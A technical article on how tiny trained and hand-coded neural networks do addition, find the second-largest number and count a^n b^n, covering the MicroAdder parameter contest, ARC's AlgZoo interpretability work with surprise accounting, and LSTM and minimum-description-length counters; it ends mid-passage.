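MicroAdder's architecture also makes long-range look-ahead impractical. Its attention depends only on position, and the attention output passes through a single number, so the network gets only one fixed-weight sum from other tokens. Finding the top digit of 9,999,999,999 + 1 from the inputs alone would require that sum to weight digits by place value over ten places, which needs more precision than float32 has. MicroAdder passes the contest's longest carries, and Papailiopoulos lists no trained entry as using float64.

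The last written digit is not enough by itself. In 21 + 12 = 33 and 28 + 15 = 43, the network first writes a 3 and then has to add the tens digits 2 and 1, but the correct next digit is 3 in one case and 4 in the other. Some attention must therefore go to the previous pair, and a small share is sufficient. Let s be the sum of the current pair, s′ the sum of the previous pair and o the digit written for it. Then

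s + 0.1 × (s′ − o)

is either the correct total, including the carry, or 0.1 below it. For 28 + 15 this gives 3 + 0.1 × (13 − 3) = 4, and for 21 + 12 it gives 3 + 0.1 × (3 − 3) = 3. MicroAdder has the parts for such a calculation, but that does not prove it works this way. One could overwrite the digit it has just written and check whether the next one changes. With pure look-ahead it would not.

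The guide describes the two feedforward units as a push-pull pair that detects whether the digits add up to 10 or more. With a single unit, the network got only 60% of the digits right. This fits N8python's hand-coded network, which also needs two units to build a step from 0 to 1.

*Arithmetic in Transformers Explained* (2024) sets a higher standard of evidence by using ablation to test its explanation of larger trained networks. It traces cascading carries to particular parts of a network, then disables parts and observes which answers go wrong. MicroAdder's digit arc and attention pattern are fairly well understood, but explaining its carry and normalization weights would require similar tests.

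### From 242 parameters to 57

Zarechnev started from a 242-parameter network by another contestant, JackCai, and shrank it in twelve steps, keeping a perfect score after each. He often found the next step by looking for redundancy in the trained weights. For example, an earlier version placed the digits on an ellipse whose two axes were within 0.5% of each other after training, so he replaced it with a circle. In the 74-parameter version, one row of the query and key matrix was close to zero, so he removed it.

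The largest reduction, from 170 parameters to 133, came mainly from replacing two attention heads with one and shortening the vector from six entries to five. The last reduction, from 67 to 57, came from using the shared matrix for a third purpose.

Several constraints that had failed in the 170-parameter network worked in the smaller ones:

| Constraint | At 170 parameters | At 74 parameters and below |
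|---|---|---|
| One set of normalization weights for all three places | 61.5% accuracy | Works |
| Attention output reduced to one number | 0.08% accuracy | Works |
| Same matrix for attention values and final output | 94% error | Works |
| No biases in the feedforward part | Training does not converge | Works |

Zarechnev concludes that every constraint needs retesting at each size. But the number of heads, the set of tokens and the training method changed as well as the size. Luck may also have played a part, since only about one random starting point in ten succeeded at 75 parameters.

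Inspecting the weights did not always show which matrices could be shared. A single trained matrix could serve for both the attention values and the final output, even though the two matrices had a cosine similarity of −0.30 when they were separate, where 1 would mean that they pointed the same way.

### Training on harder sums

Long carries are rare in random sums, so random training data contains few examples of them. Zarechnev's early training runs drew 30% of the examples from sums with many carries and removed these once the network got more than 90% of digits right. He found that raising the share made this rule unstable, because removing the hard sums lowered the accuracy, which brought them back, and the cycle repeated. He then raised the share to 80% and reduced it to zero on a fixed schedule.

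With the old method, about one seed (the number that determines the random starting weights) in ten succeeded at 75 parameters. With the new one, all three seeds Zarechnev tried succeeded at 74. If the success rate were still one in ten, the chance of three successes in a row would be one in a thousand, so the improvement is very likely real. But a method that works 40% of the time would also produce three successes about once in 16 attempts, so three seeds are too few to support his claim of "100% of random seeds". The repository, evindor's *MicroAdder*, lists three working seeds for the 74-parameter network but only one each for the 67- and 57-parameter versions.

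In the final network, the share of completely correct answers stayed near zero for a long time, then rose sharply around step 44,000. Zarechnev calls this grokking, although the network had not fitted its training examples first and was still getting 30% to 50% of the digits wrong in the early phase. The training schedule's carry-heavy examples ended at step 45,000, and the 67-parameter version improved sharply around step 46,000, so the schedule may have determined the timing. Training with more random seeds would help to settle this. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) measures grokking as a success rate over many seeds, using a transformer of about 12,000 parameters.

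### Other trained adders

The smallest trained entry on the April leaderboard has 62 parameters, and MicroAdder appears there in its 67-parameter version. The contestant tbukic built the 62-parameter network from a single Qwen3 layer with three numbers per token. Like MicroAdder, it places the digits on an arc, which it defines with three parameters. It saves more parameters by using one matrix for both keys and values, and by reusing the transposed query matrix for the attention output. In both networks, a person chose the arc shape and training found the values of its parameters.

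Liu trained a 181-parameter network that replaces attention with short convolutions, which take weighted sums of neighbouring items using the same learned weights at every position. The network takes digits directly as numbers. Its first layer gives similar weights to the two digits in each place, and the weights for successive places are in a ratio of roughly 1:10:100. Training therefore produced place-value coding again, but over three places instead of ten.

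Liu had first designed a network by hand with weights of 0.01, 0.1 and 1. It needs only about ten parameters but fails when a carry comes from too far away. He expected it to be 99.5% accurate, which would have been enough for the contest. That figure matches the accuracy per digit, but the contest counts whole answers. A digit is wrong if the two places below it both add up to 9 and a carry arrives from further down, which has a chance of about 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5, or one in 200. This can happen at eight places in a ten-digit sum, so about 3.5% of whole answers would be wrong.

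According to Liu, graded weights such as 0.01, 0.1 and 1 are hard to learn, and ReLU units can get stuck at 0 if their initial weights are bad, so he made the trained network much larger than the design required.

### What the gap measures

Zarechnev compares the 57 trained parameters with hand-coded networks of 36 to 40 and gives a ratio of 1.43, which he interprets as the effect of not knowing the solution in advance. This ratio uses 40 as the denominator; using 36 would have given 1.58. The ratio rose to 5.7 with the 10-parameter network on the April leaderboard, and Ganesan's 5-parameter network brings it to 11.4.

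Zarechnev treated 36 parameters as the minimum, but a working network only proves that the minimum is no higher than its own size. Likewise, 57 is only the smallest size anyone has managed to train. The ratio between trained and hand-coded sizes therefore depends partly on how much effort people have put into each kind of network, and it can change without the trained network getting worse. Ideas also pass between the two kinds. For example, MicroAdder's rotation angle, which saved 11 parameters, comes from a 40-parameter hand-coded network.

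Litzenberger doubts that training could find his hand-coded 36-parameter network, partly because its output scores are so large. The scores grow with place value, so those for consecutive candidate digits, such as 3 and 4, can differ by 10 billion in the first position of the answer and by 1 in the last. The training error grows with these differences, so a step size small enough for mistakes in the first digit would be far too small to correct the last.

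The place values would also have to be almost exact. If training produced a base of 9.999999999 instead of 10, adding 5,000,000,000 to itself would leave a remainder of about 1 instead of 0 after the network had written the leading 1. Litzenberger fixes the base as a constant, so an optimiser would not have to find it, but training would still need float64, which almost nobody uses to train networks.

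Ganesan's network is a more realistic target because it handles one digit place at a time and tolerates larger errors. Training its five parameters from random values would measure the gap between hand-set and trained networks more cleanly, since both would have the same architecture. The saturated carry gate would give an ordinary optimiser almost no gradient to follow, but the contest also accepts evolutionary search, which does not need gradients. A search over only five parameters might well succeed, which would lower the trained record from 57 parameters to 5.

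## Recurrent networks that find the second-largest number

The adders take whole digits as input, so a well-placed threshold can leave a gap between right and wrong answers. A network that compares real numbers has no such gap, because two inputs can be arbitrarily close. Its accuracy depends on how precisely it places a boundary line.

*AlgZoo* is a collection of tiny trained neural networks that perform simple algorithmic tasks and have between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation, released it in January 2026 as a set of test cases for people trying to understand neural networks completely. ARC believes it more or less fully understands one of the networks, which has 32 parameters. It also put substantial effort into understanding one with 432, about the size of Primozic's binary adder, but did not succeed.

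### One design at three sizes

ARC has spent most of its time on recurrent networks that read a sequence of real numbers and name the position of the second-largest. For the sequence 2, 5, 3, 1, the answer is the third position. The equations are

h₀ = 0

h_{t+1} = ReLU(W_hh·h_t + W_hi·x_t)

outputs = W_oh·h_n

Here x₀, x₁, … are the inputs, h_t is the hidden state after t inputs, and n is the length of the sequence. There is one output for each position, and the largest output is the network's answer. The units have no biases. With d hidden units, the three tables of weights contain d + d² + nd parameters:

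| Hidden units | Sequence length | Input weights | State weights | Output weights | Total | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 10 | about 99.99% |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 16 | 12 | 32 | 98.5% |
| 16 | 10 | 16 | 256 | 160 | 432 | 95.3% |

ARC measures accuracy on inputs drawn independently from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

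### Ten parameters and six flat pieces

With two inputs, the second-largest number is the smaller one, so the position of the smaller input should have the larger output. Let D be the output for position 1 minus the output for position 0. D should be positive when x₀ > x₁ and negative when x₁ > x₀.

Because the units are ReLUs, D is a piecewise-linear function of the two inputs. Without biases, doubling both inputs doubles every activation and leaves the same units switched on. The boundaries between the pieces are therefore rays from the origin.

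ARC first rescales the hidden units. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number changes nothing, so the input weights can become exactly 1 and −1. If A and B are the two units' values after the first input, their values after the second are

A′ = ReLU(x₁ − pA + qB)

B′ = ReLU(−x₁ + rA − sB)

In the trained network, p and s lie between 0 and 1, while q and r are at least 1. The signs of the output weights make D = vB′ − uA′, where u and v are positive.

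Suppose x₀ is positive. Then A = x₀ and B = 0, and there are three pieces:

| Where x₁ lies | Units switched on | D |
|---|---|---|
| Below p·x₀ | B′ | v(r·x₀ − x₁) |
| Between p·x₀ and r·x₀ | Both | (up + vr)·x₀ − (u + v)·x₁ |
| Above r·x₀ | A′ | u(p·x₀ − x₁) |

D has the correct sign in the top and bottom rows whatever the exact weights. The line x₀ = x₁ runs through the middle piece, so D has the correct sign everywhere in that piece only if the coefficients up + vr and u + v are equal. A negative x₀ gives three more pieces of the same kind, with s and q in place of p and r, and another pair of coefficients that must be equal.

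Individual weights can vary as long as the resulting coefficients match. For example, p = 0.8 and r = 1.2 give equal coefficients when u = v. In the trained network, the coefficients agree to about 1 part in 2,048 in both middle pieces.

The error rate follows from this figure. If one coefficient is larger than the other by 1 part in 2,048, the network's decision boundary has a slope of 1 + 1/2,048 instead of 1, which turns it by about 1/4,096 of a radian. The network gives the wrong answer in the two thin wedges between its boundary and the true line, one on each side of the origin. Their combined angle is about 1/2,048 of a radian. Because the two-dimensional bell curve is the same in every direction, the share of inputs that fall in the wedges is this angle divided by the full circle, which is 1/(2π × 2,048), or about 1 in 13,000. ARC measured almost the same error rate by running the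 network.

To halve the error rate, the coefficients in each middle piece must agree to roughly one more binary digit. In the example with p = 0.8, raising r from 1.2 to 1.21 makes the coefficients differ by 0.5%, and that wedge alone causes about one error in 2,500.

### A version with weights of 1 and −1

The analysis led ARC to a hand-coded network of the same size that makes no errors. It sets p, q, r and s to 1, so that all ten weights are 1 or −1:

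| Table | Weights |
|---|---|
| Input to hidden (W_hi) | 1 and −1 |
| Hidden to hidden (W_hh) | −1, 1 for the first unit; 1, −1 for the second |
| Hidden to output (W_oh) | 1, −1 for position 0; −1, 1 for position 1 |

For the input (3, 1), the first step gives ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−3) = 0, so the hidden state is (3, 0). At the second step, the first unit receives −3 + 0 + 1 = −2 and the second receives 3 − 0 − 1 = 2, so the state becomes (0, 2). The outputs are 0 − 2 = −2 and 0 + 2 = 2. The larger output is for position 1, so the network correctly identifies the position of the smaller number.

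In general, the final state is (ReLU(x₁ − x₀), ReLU(x₀ − x₁)), and the outputs are x₁ − x₀ and x₀ − x₁. The network subtracts one input from the other, and the sign of the difference determines its answer. This solution is readable and has no more parameters than the trained one, which does nearly the same thing with weights that only just balance.

However, the hand-coded version is no more tolerant of errors. Its middle pieces have disappeared, and the boundaries between the remaining pieces lie exactly on the line x₀ = x₁. Changing r from 1 to 1.01 opens up a middle piece whose coefficients differ by 0.5%, which again causes about one error in 2,500.

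### Estimating accuracy from the weights

ARC wants an explanation of a trained network to give a numerical estimate of how well the network performs, derived from its weights. Running the network on random inputs and counting the errors does not qualify, because that measures how often the network is right without explaining why.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* calls an estimate mechanistic when it is deduced from the network's structure, though ARC has no formal definition. For example, suppose a rough analysis of a function of n bits suggests that its average output is 0, and then 100 inputs all produce 1. Sampling would put the average at about 1. A mechanistic estimate would be 100/2ⁿ, because it counts the 100 known outputs and keeps the estimated average of 0 for the rest. Raising the estimate to 1 would require a structural reason why the other inputs also give 1.

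The practical motive is to estimate the probability of rare failures. Suppose a network causes a catastrophe only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The combined probability is 10^−18, which is too low to observe by sampling, but someone who knew this structure could estimate the three probabilities separately with about three million runs and multiply them.

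Sampling is still a strong baseline. With N random inputs, its average squared error is the variance of the output divided by N. ARC conjectures that for every network design, there is a mechanistic method that does at least as well in the time it takes to run the network N times, if given a suitable explanation of the particular network. The explanation can be about as long as the list of weights. ARC requires the method to work on average over many related questions so that the explanation can't simply contain the answer.

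For the 10-parameter network, computing the wedge angles takes a handful of operations, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to reach the same accuracy. For the 432-parameter network, 10,000 random sequences are enough to estimate the network's accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points, and ARC would consider matching sampling there a major breakthrough.

ARC intends an algorithm to use its explanations, and expects that explanations of large networks may be as incomprehensible to people as the networks themselves. An explanation could therefore pass ARC's test without being readable. However, a short, correct outline of a network's method may leave out too much detail about rounding and leakage to predict how often the network fails.

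### Counting surprise in bits

ARC uses a stricter test, surprise accounting, to decide whether an explanation is complete. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* defines the total surprise as the surprise of the explanation plus the surprise that remains once the explanation is known, both measured in bits. A coincidence with a chance of one in 2^k counts as k bits.

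ARC's worked example is a logic circuit with eight inputs that always outputs TRUE. It has a top half and a bottom half that read the same inputs, and a final gate that combines them. Better explanations lower the total:

| Explanation | Bits for the explanation | Bits of surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
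| The bottom half is the exact negation of the top half | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each of the 256 possible inputs contributes one bit, because its output could be TRUE or FALSE. Knowing that the final gate is an OR makes each TRUE less surprising, because an OR gate with random inputs gives TRUE three-quarters of the time. The last explanation leaves no uncertainty about the output, because "something or its opposite" is always true. Its 23 bits come from checking that the gates in the two halves match.

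The tally depends on the assumed alternatives. The final gate costs one bit only if AND was the sole alternative and equally likely.

ARC says it fully understands a network when the total surprise is no more than the amount of optimisation that selected the network. Optimisation is also measured in bits. If only one in 2^k random settings of the weights would perform as well, training did k bits of selection. A network that has memorised arbitrary facts may have no rule to find, in which case a lookup table meets the standard if no other explanation has a lower total surprise.

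For the 10-parameter network, ARC counts about 40 bits:

| What has to be checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of the ten weights | 10 |
| Whether each state weight is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 4 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of the four outer pieces | 4 |
| The coefficients agree to 1 part in 2,048 in both middle pieces | 22 |

These checks give the error rate nearly exactly, so they leave almost nothing unexplained. The tally could be slightly lower, at 36 bits, without repeated checks. In each outer piece, the ratio of the coefficients is p, q, r or s, so comparing the coefficients repeats the check of that weight's size.

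More than half of the surprise comes from a numerical coincidence, the close agreement of two pairs of coefficients. A description that listed only which units switch on in each region would leave out this coincidence.

ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of optimisation that went into the network, because training probably had to tune the coefficients until they nearly agreed. ARC did not measure that amount independently. The ten weights take up 320 bits in float32, which is an upper limit, so the claim of full understanding depends on a reasonable guess about how far below 320 bits the true figure is.

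### Why checking every piece stops working

ARC calls its analysis of the smallest network "brute force" because it goes through the linear pieces one at a time. This is easy with six pieces, but each further step of the sequence applies the ReLUs again and can split every existing piece, so the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the length of the sequence.

The 432-parameter network has 16 units and runs for ten steps, which gives 160 on-or-off outcomes for each input. Many combinations of these outcomes never occur, but an explanation that uses even one bit for each combination that does occur soon becomes longer than the network itself. The weights take up 13,824 bits in float32, so training cannot have done more than 13,824 bits of selection. Going through the combinations would also take far longer than estimating the accuracy by sampling.

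The 32-parameter network is already large enough for the number of checks to matter. ARC reduced that number by using approximate symmetries, which let one calculation stand for several similar pieces. Notes by ARC's Jacob Hilton give two estimates of the network's accuracy, which use different symmetries and different amounts of computation. Both are roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC is less certain that it fully understands this network than the smaller one, but the analysis again led to a better hand-coded version, which is 99.99% accurate instead of 98.5%.

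### Running maximums in the 432-parameter network

For the largest of the three networks, ARC looked for units with a recognisable job. After rescaling, five of the 16 units have weights close to 0, 1 or −1 and receive almost nothing from the other 11. In ARC's numbering, and with x as the newest input, they follow these approximate rules:

- Unit 2 becomes ReLU(unit 2 + unit 4).
- Unit 4 becomes ReLU(x − unit 2 − unit 4).
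- Unit 6 becomes ReLU(unit 2 − x).
- Unit 7 becomes ReLU(unit 2 + unit 4 − x).
- Unit 1 becomes ReLU(unit 2 + unit 4 + unit 6 − unit 7 − x).

Units 2 and 4 together track the largest number so far. Unit 2 holds the maximum of all inputs before the newest one, or 0 if they were all negative. Unit 4 holds the amount by which the newest input exceeds that maximum, so the two units sum to the current maximum. This works because ReLU(a − b) equals the larger of a and b, minus b.

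The other three units hold a maximum minus the newest input. Unit 7 uses the maximum of all inputs. Unit 6 leaves out the input just before the newest, and unit 1 leaves out the one before that. With exact weights, the sequence 2, 5, 3, 1 gives:

| Newest input | Unit 2 | Unit 4 | Unit 7 | Unit 6 | Unit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
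| 1 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

At the end, unit 7 is 4, which is the largest number, 5, minus the newest input, 1. Unit 1 leaves out the 5, so it is 2, which is the second-largest number, 3, minus the same input.

The final values of the five units do not determine the position of the second-largest number. They are the same for a sequence that starts 5, 3, 1 and one that starts 5, 1, 3, each followed by seven zeros, even though the correct positions differ. The outputs depend only on the final hidden state, so the final values of the other 11 units must differ between the two sequences.

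ARC could not explain most of those units, which have many substantial connections. It extended the leave-one-out idea by hand-coding a network that computes the maximum with each of the ten numbers left out. This network is more accurate than the trained one, at 99%, but also larger, with 22 hidden units and 726 parameters. ARC could not match most of the trained network's units to units in the hand-coded one, so the design does not show how the trained network does the task.

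ARC's account also leaves out the errors that arise because the five units' weights are only close to whole numbers. The network reuses these weights at every step, so the errors can build up. If units 2 and 4 passed on 99% of the maximum each time, for example, a maximum from the first input would have lost about 9% of its value after nine more steps. The errors become more important in units that combine several others, so the account does not predict the network's 95.3% accuracy.

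ARC expects that a good estimate will need to combine this search for recognisable units with the piece-by-piece analysis of the smaller networks, and that an algorithm will have to carry out most of this search and analysis. It has posed an open challenge to estimate the 432-parameter network's accuracy from its weights at least as efficiently as sampling does. Since a single estimate could be right by luck, ARC suggests adding noise to the weights and averaging the squared error over many altered networks.

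### Readers' attempts and later work

At least two readers worked on the problem in the comments on ARC's *AlgZoo*. One studied units 1, 6 and 7 together with unit 8, which ARC had not identified. The signals these units receive from the hidden state closely follow a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with weights that depend on how long ago the largest number arrived. This formula accounts for 99.2% of the variation, though only about 95% for some subsets of the data. The reader had only a partial idea of how the network's weights produce the pattern and did not know how the network tracks the position of the second-largest number.

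Another reader set all inputs except the two largest to zero, and the network's accuracy rose to 100%. Its mistakes on ordinary sequences must therefore come from interference by the other eight numbers. Disabling almost any unit lowered the accuracy sharply, so the 11 unexplained units are not redundant.

When only two inputs are non-zero, the hidden state moves along a spiral as the sequence continues, and the output weights convert its angle into a position. This is similar to the adders that place digits on a circle. A smaller shift, about a quarter of the size, indicates whether the largest number came before or after the second-largest.

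ARC replied that this was getting close, but asked for an estimate of accuracy that derived the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. The reader then worked out which ReLUs are on at each step. Once that is fixed, the remaining steps reduce to a single matrix, which linear algebra can analyse. However, each ordered pair of positions has a different matrix, so a sequence of ten needs 90. The matrices also describe only the simplified inputs, on which the network makes no mistakes, so they cannot explain its 4.7% error rate.

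ARC has since made more progress on untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) studies ordinary feedforward networks, called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), with random weights. Its method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates the means, variances, correlations and higher-order statistics of each layer from those of the layer before. For ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it estimates the average output more accurately than sampling does across a wide range of computation limits, in some cases by a factor of more than 100.

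The method does not carry over directly to AlgZoo. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction, with trained networks as the much harder inductive step. ARC also expects even random recurrent networks to be much harder than random MLPs, because reusing the same weights at every step lets structure build up that would otherwise be very unlikely.

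ARC also launched a public contest with the company AIcrowd to improve its estimates, again for random MLPs. ARC's later posts report no solution for the 432-parameter network. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 overview, an ARC researcher writes that the group does not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem in which an estimate must account for learned structure. He adds that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag" for the approach.

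## Three ways a small network can count

AlgZoo's recurrent networks read at most ten numbers, so an error in a weight can build up over only ten steps. In a counting task, the sequence can be any length. A standard example is recognising the language aⁿbⁿ, the strings of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as ab, aabb and aaabbb. No finite-state machine can recognise this language, because it would need a separate state for every n.

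Researchers usually turn the task into prediction. The network reads one symbol at a time and predicts the next. It cannot predict when the first b will come, but the first b is always followed by n − 1 more b's and then the end of the string. To predict the end correctly, the network must have stored n in its hidden state.

### Shrinking on a, growing on b

Wiles and Elman (1995), in *Learning to count without a counter*, trained 20 recurrent networks on strings with n from 1 to 11. Each network had two inputs, two sigmoid hidden units and two outputs, which makes 16 parameters if every hidden and output unit has a bias. Both hidden units oscillated, although Wiles and Elman had expected to find one whose activation rose or fell steadily with each a. Rodriguez, Wiles and Elman (1999), in *A recurrent neural network that learns to count*, used dynamical systems theory to explain how such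 a network keeps count.

A simplified version needs only one number, which starts at 1. Each a halves it and each b doubles it, so after n a's the count is stored as 2^−n. The string is over when the number rises above 0.75. For aaabbb, this gives:

| Symbol read | start | a | a | a | b | b | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored number | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |

This works for every n only if the two factors multiply to exactly 1. If each b multiplies by 1.99 instead of 2, every matched pair of letters multiplies the number by 0.995, and it ends at 0.995ⁿ instead of 1. For n = 100 that is about 0.61, so the network would continue as if another b were due. The same error would occur for every n from 58 up.

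*Representation Beyond Finite States*, by Wiles, Blair and Bodén, describes the same mechanism in a trained network. Each a moves the two activations closer to the point (0.44, 0.03), multiplying their distance from it by about 0.775. The first b moves them near a second point, (0.05, 0.41), and each further b multiplies their distance from that point by about 1.36. The last b pushes them across a line set by the output weights. The product of the two factors is about 1.05, close to the value of 1 at which the expansion would exactly reverse the contraction.

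A technical report, *Representing the Structure of a Simple Context-Free Language* (1995), lists the rates for four networks trained on short strings:

| Largest n handled | Rate for a | Rate for b | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.242 | 1.29 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.408 | 0.832 | 0.34 |
| 16 | −0.710 | −1.455 | 1.03 |
| 25 | −0.637 | −1.536 | 0.98 |

A negative rate means that the activations jump from one side of the point to the other at each step, which is the oscillation that surprised Wiles and Elman. The two networks with matching rates went well beyond the usual training limit of n = 11, but they are also the two that oscillate, so four networks are too few to show which property mattered more. Even with matching rates, the first b must place the activations as close to the second point as the a's had brought them to the first, or the jump would obscure the tiny distance that stores n.

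The number format sets another limit. In the simplified version, the stored number shrinks towards 0, where float32 can represent values as small as 2^−149. The trained network's activation shrinks towards 0.44, where neighbouring float32 numbers are 2^−25 apart. If each a halved the activation's distance from 0.44, that distance would fall below the spacing after about 25 a's. If each a multiplied it by 0.775, this would take about 68 a's. *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) proves that simple recurrent networks with finite precision recognise exactly the languages that finite-state machines do, so every such network must fail on aⁿbⁿ at some n.

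### Why training kept losing the solution

After 2 million training symbols, four of Wiles and Elman's 20 networks handled strings up to n = 12 and one reached n = 18. After another million, none worked beyond n = 11. Wiles and Elman then adjusted the recurrent weights of their best network by hand and extended its range to n = 85, so the architecture could count much further than it had learned to in training.

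Wiles and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the rates the network needs. To fit in many steps, one rate must be slightly below 1 in size and the other slightly above. A small change in the weights can then turn shrinking into growing, and the slope that the optimiser follows becomes large and erratic. The optimiser approaches the solution, overshoots and has to start again. A hill-climbing method avoided this by keeping a weight change only when it improved predictions on the test strings, and it reached n = 49.

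In *Inductive Bias in Context-Free Language Learning*, Tonkes, Blair and Wiles fixed some weights at the values from a successful network and trained the rest. This did not reliably help, and similar choices of fixed weights had very different effects.

Whether this network contains a counter depends partly on how "counter" is defined. Wiles and Elman thought it did not, because the activations at a given moment do not reveal the current count. But in the simplified version the count is the logarithm of the stored number, and Rodriguez's later paper *Simple Recurrent Networks Learn Context-Free and Context-Sensitive Languages by Counting* describes the network as counting up and down. Wiles and colleagues point out that a finite-state description of the network that reached n = 49 would need 100 states, while a description using two matched rates is much shorter. However, the shorter description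 has to give both rates to several digits to predict where the network fails.

### Counting with saturated gates

Long short-term memory (LSTM), a recurrent design from 1997, can add and subtract instead. Each unit has a memory cell c, which it updates as follows:

c_t = f_t·c_{t−1} + i_t·g_t

h_t = o_t·tanh(c_t)

The gates f, i and o are sigmoids of weighted sums of the current input and the previous h, so they lie between 0 and 1. The candidate g is the tanh of a similar sum. *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) gives settings that turn the cell into a counter. In these settings, f and i stay at 1, and g is 1 for each a and −1 for each b, so the cell holds the number of a's minus the number of b's.

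All these values lie at the ends of the range of a sigmoid or tanh, so any sufficiently large weights will produce them, and nothing has to match as precisely as the two rates do. The margin also does not shrink as n grows, because tanh(c) is 0 when the letters balance and at least 0.76 when any a is unmatched.

However, a sigmoid never quite reaches 1. With an input of 10, a forget gate f is 0.99995 and keeps about 96% of the cell's value over 1,000 steps. With an input of 5, it keeps only 0.1%. Even the 4% loss can make the count wrong. The a's enter the cell before the b's and lose more of their value, so after n of each the cell holds roughly −0.000045n² instead of 0. If the network ended the string when the cell fell below 0.5, it would stop one b too early from n = 106 onwards. If the gate's input exceeds about 17, float32 rounds the gate to exactly 1 and the cell keeps its full value.

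The gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler design from 2014, cannot count this way. Its update is h_t = z_t·h_{t−1} + (1 − z_t)·g_t, a weighted average that stays between −1 and 1. Keeping all of the old value requires z_t = 1, which gives the new value zero weight, so nothing can be added. A GRU can still count over a limited range in small steps, like the 0.04 steps of the bracket counter. It can also divide its state by a fixed number at every step, as in the shrinking half of the contraction counter. Both methods need gates at precise intermediate values, which are harder to find and maintain than saturated ones.

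Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM and a GRU with ten units each on aⁿbⁿ and on aⁿbⁿcⁿ, which requires a second counter:

| Test | LSTM | GRU |
|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ, trained up to n = 100 | Correct up to n = 256 | Accepts one b too many from n = 39 |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ, trained up to n = 50 | Correct up to n = 100 | Accepts 9 a's, 10 b's and 12 c's |
| Accuracy on 1,000 random strings, aⁿbⁿ | 100% | 87.0% |
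| Accuracy on 1,000 random strings, aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 98.6% | 86.9% |

The random strings are a demanding test because their letter counts differ by only a few. In plots, some of the LSTM's cells clearly climb and then descend, whereas the GRU's activations are much harder to interpret. Beyond n = 256, the LSTM begins to accept one b too many because its gates are not fully saturated. A difference of 0.002 between what it adds for an a and what it subtracts for a b would be enough to cause this error, since the difference adds up to half a unit by n = 250.

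Although Weiss and colleagues call LSTM counting unbounded, in float32 it stops at 16,777,216, where adding 1 no longer changes the total. That limit is still far higher than any count a contraction counter could store.

### An exact LSTM, built by hand

*Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2024) follows this recipe to build an LSTM with three cells. Two cells hold a constant 1 and the third counts. Of the 96 weights and biases that control the cells and gates, only 16 are nonzero, and each of those is 127, −127 or 254. In float32, a gate is exactly 1 when its input is 127 and exactly 0 when its input is −127. The output gate exposes whichever cell corresponds to the latest symbol, so the counter affects the prediction only after a b. The network was correct on every test string up to n = 1,500, and its design works for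 any n.

For comparison, they trained LSTMs of the same size with 3,360 combinations of settings, usually on strings up to n = 21. The best one was correct up to n = 72. From n = 73, it ended the string one b early, and one of its cells dipped slightly below 0 near the end, as a leaking counter would. The trained and hand-built networks had almost the same prediction error on the training strings because these were too short to reveal the leak.

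### Charging for every bit

In *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (2022), Lan, Geyer and colleagues trained networks on a score that distinguishes an exact weight from one that is nearly right. The score is the number of bits needed to write down the network plus the number needed to write down the training data with the network's help. A symbol that the network gives probability 1/2 takes one bit, and a symbol it predicts with certainty takes none.

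The description of the network starts with the number of units. For each unit, it lists the activation function, the bias if there is one, and the outgoing connections. A linear activation takes no bits, squaring takes 2, ReLU, sigmoid and rounding down take 4 each, and a step function takes 8. For each connection, the description gives the number of the target unit, the weight, and one bit for whether the connection acts immediately or at the next time step.

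Weights are fractions. A sign bit comes first, followed by the numerator and the denominator. The code for a whole number consists of as many 1s as it has binary digits, then a 0, then the digits themselves, so that a reader can tell where it ends. In this code 2 is 11010 and 5 is 1110101, and the weight 2/5 takes 1 + 5 + 7 = 13 bits. Other weights cost:

| Weight | Fraction | Bits |
|---|---|---|
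| 1 | 1/1 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 1/10 | 13 |
| 127 | 127/1 | 19 |
| 128 | 128/1 | 21 |
| 0.02234 | 1,117/50,000 | 57 |

Lan, Chemla and Katzir chose 127 rather than 128 for their LSTM to save these two bits. The choice of code matters, since the bracket counter's step of 0.04, or 1/25, takes 15 bits in this code, while 1/32 takes 17 even though it is simpler in binary.

An ordinary optimiser cannot minimise this score because the number of bits jumps up and down as a weight changes, so it has no useful slope. Lan, Geyer and colleagues instead ran an evolutionary search for 25,000 generations on 125,000 networks, divided into 250 groups that occasionally exchanged members. The networks began with no hidden units. At each step the search picked two networks at random, copied the one with the better score, altered the copy and replaced the other network with it. An alteration could add or remove a unit,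 connection or bias, change an activation function, or change the sign, numerator or denominator of a weight.

### A counter with a proof

For aⁿbⁿ, the search found a network with one hidden unit. The unit keeps its previous value, receives 2 for each a and has a bias of −1, so it rises by 1 for each a and falls by 1 for each b. There is one output for each possible next symbol. To obtain probabilities, Lan, Geyer and colleagues replace negative outputs with 0 and divide the rest by their total:

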